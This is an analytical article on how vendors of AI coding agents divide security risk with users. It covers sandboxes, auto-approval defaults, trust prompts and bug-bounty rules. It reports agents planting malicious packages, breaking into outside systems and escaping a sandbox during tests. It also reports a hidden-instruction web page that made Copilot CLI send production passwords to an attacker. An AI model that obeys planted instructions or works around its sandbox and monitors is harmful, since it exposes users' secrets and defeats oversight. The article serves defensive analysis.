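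Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary, yet it took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside system, in a third of the hacking exercises. Operators therefore can't assume that a model that stays within a sandbox will also respect limits set only in the prompt.

These percentages don't predict how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary work. The tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, and in the hacking exercise another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic can't tell how much of this behaviour would occur on real systems, but the incidents with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 suggest that some of it might.

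Impossible tasks occur in normal use, and a strict sandbox creates some of them. If a coding agent needs a package that the network rules block, it can't finish the job as asked, and it may report the problem or look for a way around the block. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they start, because agents facing an unreachable target often look for other ways to complete it. An operator would be sensible to do the same check before leaving a confined agent to work overnight.

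### Drawing the boundary elsewhere

Defenders of confinement reply that these failures call for better boundaries. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar says OpenAI's case is more about containment than about an attacker. He argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome, and he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure.

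The incidents offer plenty of support for confinement. Replit separated development from production. Railway moved towards narrower and shorter-lived tokens. Anthropic now wants cybersecurity tests to run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default and with the keys to the model kept outside. It also wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should have the model look for weaknesses in it, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A monitor should follow each run and end it if the model goes out of scope.

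The reply is also a little too easy to make, because after almost any accident someone can describe a boundary that would have prevented it. It matters more whether the operator could have drawn that boundary beforehand and still had a useful agent. Replit's customer didn't need a development agent to have write access to production, and PocketOS didn't need a staging task to have a token that could delete the production database. The hacking tests needed no internet connection at all. In all these cases, a tighter limit would have barely reduced the agent's usefulness.

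To contain the flaws that Pillar found, the editor, its extensions and the container service would all have to run inside the same isolated environment as the agent, without the developer's personal credentials. A virtual machine or a cloud workspace can do this, but the developer loses some of the convenience of working directly on their own computer. The protection ends if they copy the project to their laptop and open it there before checking what the agent changed.

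OpenAI's escape would have been harder to prevent with a better configuration, because its models exploited a flaw that nobody knew about. Another layer can help, such as a second sandbox or a monitor that stops a run when a model starts probing its surroundings. Anthropic has built such a monitor, which blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

Even with narrower credentials, an agent can also misunderstand what a user means by "old branches". The server could keep deleted branches for a few days, as Railway now does with deleted volumes, so the user could restore any that the agent deleted by mistake. That delay wouldn't help with the GitHub token in Anthropic's log, because once someone else has copied a secret, the owner can only replace it.

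## How vendors differ on who carries the risk

When an agent causes harm, its vendor has to decide whether the product failed or the user made a poor choice. Vendors don't all decide the same way. After Pillar Security's disclosures in July 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex, but Google left two flaws in Antigravity unpatched.

Default settings also divide responsibility between vendor and user. A vendor can make the decision for the user by turning network access off by default, or leave it on and expect the user to decide, though the user may not know there is a decision to make.

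### Defaults in four products

GitHub's Copilot CLI is a coding agent that runs in a terminal. According to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot CLI review*, it asks whether to trust the folder, then asks again the first time it wants to change files or run commands. It approves actions automatically only if the user turns that on. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw have different defaults:

| Product and date | Default permission mode | Default network access for commands | What trust covers | Who reviews risky actions | What the vendor doesn't guarantee |
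| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, December 2026 | Auto mode on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | The user's own access, unless the user turns on the sandbox | Everything in the project folder, including MCP servers it defines | A reviewer model, then the user after repeated refusals | Safety from a project's own configuration once the user trusts the folder |
| Codex, May 2026 | Edits and commands run inside a version-controlled project, and Codex asks before going further | Off | In some setups, permission to leave read-only mode | The user, or a reviewer model if the user turns on Auto-review | Complete protection from DNS rebinding, or from a malicious project run with full access in a container |
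| Copilot CLI, October 2026 | Copilot asks before it first changes files or runs commands | The user's own access, unless a sandbox limits it | MCP servers that the project defines | The user, or a model for clearly safe requests | Protection from prompt injection alone, or from changes the user accepts |
| OpenClaw, September 2026 | Commands run without approval | The host machine's access, unless the operator turns on the sandbox | The gateway, whose operators must trust each other | Nobody, unless the operator adds a check | Protection from other users of the same gateway, or from prompt injection alone |

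Suppose the stranger's issue leads each agent to try to send private code to an outside server. The Codex sandbox blocks the connection, so Codex has to ask the developer to allow it. Claude Code stops the command only if its reviewer model recognises it as a leak. Copilot CLI asks the developer unless an earlier approval covers the command, while OpenClaw runs it.

*GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) describes a newer option, assisted permissions, which GitHub made generally available on October 26. A model assesses each request to run a command, use a file path or open a web address. Clearly safe requests go ahead, and the rest go to the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent usually looks for another way after a refusal, so the user may never have to decide. GitHub's approach prompts the user more often but also gives a clearer record of who approved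 what.

A company's developers may also start with more protection than individuals do. In the Copilot app, the local sandbox is off until the user turns it on for a project, but companies can require it (GitHub, 2026). If the sandbox is on and the operating system can't enforce the requested limits, the shell returns an error instead of running the command unprotected.

### What trusting a folder authorises

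Developers often download unfamiliar projects and look through them before running anything, but opening a project with a coding agent can start programs. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes research by security company Adversa AI on Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor's command-line agent. All four read configuration files inside the project, which can define MCP servers that the agent starts as helper programs on the developer's machine.

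A malicious helper has the developer's permissions, so it can read cloud credentials or the source code of other projects and send them to an attacker. It starts before the model does any reasoning or makes any tool calls, so neither a model that resists every planted instruction nor a reviewer that checks the model's tool calls protects against it.

Each of the four agents first asks whether the developer trusts the folder, and in each one the default answer is yes. The prompts differ in how much they explain:

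| Agent | What the prompt contains |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI | A list of the helper programs by name |
| Cursor CLI | A general mention of MCP |
| Claude Code, version 2.1 and later | A question about whether the developer created the project or trusts it |
| Copilot CLI | A general question about trust, with no mention of MCP |

An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned that the project could run code through MCP. It also let the developer trust the folder with MCP turned off, but Anthropic later removed that option.

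Anthropic reviewed Adversa's report and declined it. Under Anthropic's threat model, a developer who accepts the prompt consents to everything in the project, including the MCP servers, so whatever runs afterwards doesn't breach the boundary. Adversa objects that the prompt doesn't give developers enough information about what they are agreeing to, though it doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the boundary.

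Anthropic's position is partly reasonable, because a developer who builds a downloaded project or runs its tests also runs its code, and no vendor can vouch for every project. But someone who says they trust a project may be thinking about who wrote it, without realising that a program will start when they press Enter. Anthropic could easily explain this, as its earlier prompt did. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave more detail. More detail wouldn't protect everyone, though, because a malicious helper can have an ordinary name.

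The argument that the user consented is much weaker when nobody sees the trust prompt. Companies can run Claude Code on servers that automatically build and test proposed changes. These servers have no terminal, so no prompt appears. An outsider's pull request can include its own helper program, which may gain access to the keys that the company uses to sign or deploy its software. The company chose to run an agent on outsiders' changes, but nobody decided to trust that particular pull request.

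A project can also become dangerous after a developer has trusted it. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) cites research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on malware that infected more than 400 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The malware steals cloud keys and arranges to run again whenever a developer opens a project or starts an AI coding session. Heaton advises teams to review changes to an agent's settings files as they would code.

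Companies can make some of these decisions centrally. An administrator can stop Claude Code from automatically approving the MCP servers that projects define, and individual developers can't override this. Alex Polyakov of Adversa told Help Net Security that Adversa hasn't often seen customers use this protection. Many companies may therefore be relying on each developer to approve these servers with a click, without having decided to.

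### The Copilot CLI leak

In October 2026, Adversa published a case in which a user had only asked Copilot CLI to read a web page. The tool was in autopilot mode, which carries out steps without asking the user, and the page contained hidden instructions. According to Heaton, the contents of a file of production passwords reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

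GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It told The Register, a technology news site, that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

This fits the rules of GitHub's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. A report of prompt injection qualifies only if it demonstrates a concrete effect, such as exposing another customer's data, bypassing an authorization check, or acting without a confirmation that Copilot normally requires. Copilot doesn't ask for confirmation in autopilot mode, so it is hard to argue that the leak happened without a required confirmation.

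GitHub can fairly point out that the user combined all three parts of Willison's trifecta. The agent could read the passwords, it read a stranger's page, and it could send data out. While all three remain, GitHub can't rule out that some wording will cause a leak. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, each new wording could require its own report and fix, without removing the underlying weakness.

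Adversa's results suggest that GitHub is also partly responsible. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused it. With automatic model selection, Adversa says, the user "does not choose, and does not see" which model handles the session. Even though the user chose the page, GitHub's software chose the model, which greatly affected whether the passwords leaked.

The user's choice is also a weaker reason to place the risk on the user when the agent finds the pages itself. A developer who asks for a bug fix can't know in advance which documentation sites the agent will open. People choose which pages to visit in a web browser too, but a browser maker would still treat it as a serious flaw if a page could read any file on the visitor's disk. A defender of GitHub could reply that browsers are designed to keep pages away from those files, whereas an agent in autopilot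 mode has permission to use both web pages and local files.

Heaton, a technology consultant, concludes that customers have to take responsibility for what the agent reads and what it can access while reading. Heaton recommends keeping production passwords off developers' machines, choosing a specific model, and leaving confirmation prompts on when the agent reads unfamiliar material. Keeping passwords off the machine would have protected them in Adversa's test, whichever model was running.

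Assisted permissions will make some future cases harder to classify. Under GitHub's rules, "Copilot proposes; you decide." If a model mistakenly approves a harmful command as clearly safe, the user hasn't made that decision. The rules allow a bounty when an action skips a required confirmation, but they don't specify whether a model's approval counts as confirmation.

### Agents on a vendor's platform

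A vendor can offer firmer guarantees when it controls the machine that the agent runs on. In its August 2026 guide for companies, OpenAI divides responsibility according to who manages the agent:

| Responsibility | Agent that the company runs | Agent on a provider's platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the model and processing the data sent to it | Provider | Provider |
| The agent runtime and its environment | Company | Usually the provider |
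| Keeping customers' data and agents apart | The company controls its own environment | Usually the provider |
| Credentials | Company | The provider protects any that it stores, and the company limits the access they give |
| Who may use the agent, with what data and authority | Company | Company |
| When a person must approve an action | Company | Company |

A company that moves to a provider's platform hands over much of the work of isolating the agent, but it still has to decide what the agent may do. OpenAI sells both models and a platform, so it has an interest in how these responsibilities are divided. Some of the division is hard to avoid, though, because only the customer knows whether an agent that processes invoices should also be able to renew a contract.

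Many agents use both the customer's machines and the provider's. If the customer runs the harness on its own computers, commands run there, but prompts, retrieved text and tool results may still go to the model provider. If the harness runs on a provider's platform, it may use a connector inside the customer's network. OpenAI says the customer remains responsible for the connector even when a remote agent makes the request.

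A company can connect the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex to a private network through Tailscale, a service that links machines securely. Heaton quotes Tailscale's warning that by default, "Codex could reach nearly everything in your tailnet" (Tailscale's name for such a network). OpenAI isolates Codex's container from the developer's laptop, but that doesn't limit which company machines the agent can contact through the connection. Tailscale advises companies to give the agent its own identity on the network, with its own access rules, so that it doesn't inherit the access of the person who connected it.

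GitHub offers more specific protection for its cloud agent than for Copilot CLI. The cloud agent's environment is limited to its assigned repository. Under the bounty rules, a report can qualify if the agent reaches another repository or a secret outside that environment, or if its changes reach a protected branch without the required review. A report doesn't qualify if an issue only influences what the agent does inside its own repository, or if the agent proposes insecure code.

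In the coding example, GitHub could therefore treat it as a flaw if the stranger's issue led the cloud agent to open a second private repository. If the issue led the agent to weaken a security check in its proposed fix, GitHub would expect the pull request's reviewer to notice.

GitHub also keeps some untrusted text away from the cloud agent. According to GitHub's article on its security principles for agents, the agent reads issue comments only from users with write access to the repository, so a stranger can't influence it by commenting while it works. An issue that a stranger opened can still influence the agent once someone with permission assigns the issue to it.

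### Consumer agents

OpenAI's advice suits a company in which an administrator limits the agent, an employee gives it a task, and somebody else can approve a new commitment. A person who uses an agent at home to shop or send email has to do all three jobs.

Google holds users responsible for unexpected purchases by Chrome's agent, much as GitHub holds developers responsible for changes they accept. But Chrome's agent may complete a purchase because it failed to detect that it should pause, which leaves the user no chance to accept or refuse.

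Consumers also have fewer ways to limit the damage. A company can issue a credential limited to paying one approved invoice, while a shopper's saved card may work at almost any store. OpenAI tells companies to keep records that connect each action to the person and task behind it, but a shopper disputing a payment may have only a bank statement and the agent's report of what happened.

A company can have its security staff examine a new default before employees use it. Most consumers have nobody to do this for them, so they depend more on the vendor's choice.

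### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic changed its default for individuals and small teams first. On August 7, 2026, it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users who had set a different default kept it, though some could see a one-time prompt to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for the extra computing that auto mode's reviewer uses, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off.

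Auto mode remained optional for Claude Enterprise, the Claude API and versions sold through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change, and planned to make auto mode the default for these products within about a month. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organisations, so at least some enterprises apparently still had the old default more than two months after individual users had moved to the new one.

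The new default changes which mistakes are likely to get through. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload of the same report to an internal drive failed. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. In Manual mode, the user would have had to notice the problem in a permission prompt. But a bad edit to the project is more likely to get through in auto mode, because Manual mode would have shown a permission prompt for it.

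The miss rates from Anthropic's tester study, 86.4% for people and 11.0% for auto mode, allow a rough estimate of the overall effect. Suppose a quarter of sessions use bypassPermissions mode and run everything, the rest use Manual mode, and agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands spread evenly across all sessions:

| Modes in use | Dangerous commands that run |
| --- | --- |
| 25% bypassPermissions, 75% Manual | 250 + 648 = 898 |
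| 25% bypassPermissions, 75% auto | 250 + 83 = 333 |
| All auto | 110 |

Moving everyone from Manual to auto mode prevents 565 of the 898 dangerous commands in this example. Sessions that stay in bypassPermissions mode then account for three quarters of those that still run. A new default does little for users who have already chosen that mode, although the one-time prompt may persuade some of them to switch.

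The real effect could be smaller if developers are more careful than the paid testers were. Some people also use bypassPermissions mode inside containers, where a bad command does less damage.

The October extension has less published evidence behind it. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. A reviewer that recognises dangerous shell commands well may be less reliable with actions in other apps.

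Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Part of that difference may be because more active developers choose auto mode.

When a user approves a harmful command, the vendor can point to the user's decision. In auto mode, a model supplied by the vendor decides instead, often because the vendor made that mode the default. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, but users still have to deal with the mistakes. For actions that break a hard rule, such as sending secrets to an outside server, Anthropic returns the decision to the user, who has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

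Administrators can choose a default for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so it no longer depends on manually maintained lists of allowed commands. A company that does this takes on some of the responsibility that Anthropic has for individual users, because its own administrators chose the mode.

### Risks that operators still have to test

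A vendor's definition of a vulnerability is a poor guide to everything that can go wrong. OpenAI's guide lists eight kinds of attack and failure for companies to test. It also cites the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks. Several of OpenAI's eight categories include problems that vendors leave partly to their customers:

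| Risk | What OpenAI tells companies to check | Current practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Untrusted content can't authorise sensitive actions | GitHub and OpenClaw don't treat injection alone as a vulnerability |
| Tool misuse | Actions stay within the task, including when the agent combines several tools | OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default |
| Supply-chain compromise | Someone reviews new capabilities and updates | Anthropic treats trust in a folder as consent to the MCP servers it defines |
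| Disclosure of sensitive data | Limits on data access and outside actions work | Codex turns the network off by default, while Claude Code relies on its reviewer unless the user turns on the sandbox |

Copilot CLI would fail OpenAI's check for prompt injection, because text on a web page was enough to make the agent leak passwords. This doesn't contradict GitHub's decision, since its bounty programme only determines which reports GitHub will pay for.

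OpenAI advises companies to trace the path from untrusted text to a harmful action, then find a limit that would hold even if the agent followed instructions in that text. They should test the limit by placing harmful instructions in otherwise useful content, and set clear conditions for repeating the review. A vendor changing a default setting, as in the move to auto mode, would be a sensible condition. OpenAI also suggests that companies adopting outside tools ask the suppliers for threat models and past security audits.

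Companies should also know which software each agent contains. OpenAI recommends listing an agent's components in a bill of materials, and gives an OWASP project for producing one as an example. If the list included every model that might handle a session, a company using Copilot CLI could check it for the model that leaked passwords in half of Adversa's attempts, and choose one of the two models that refused.
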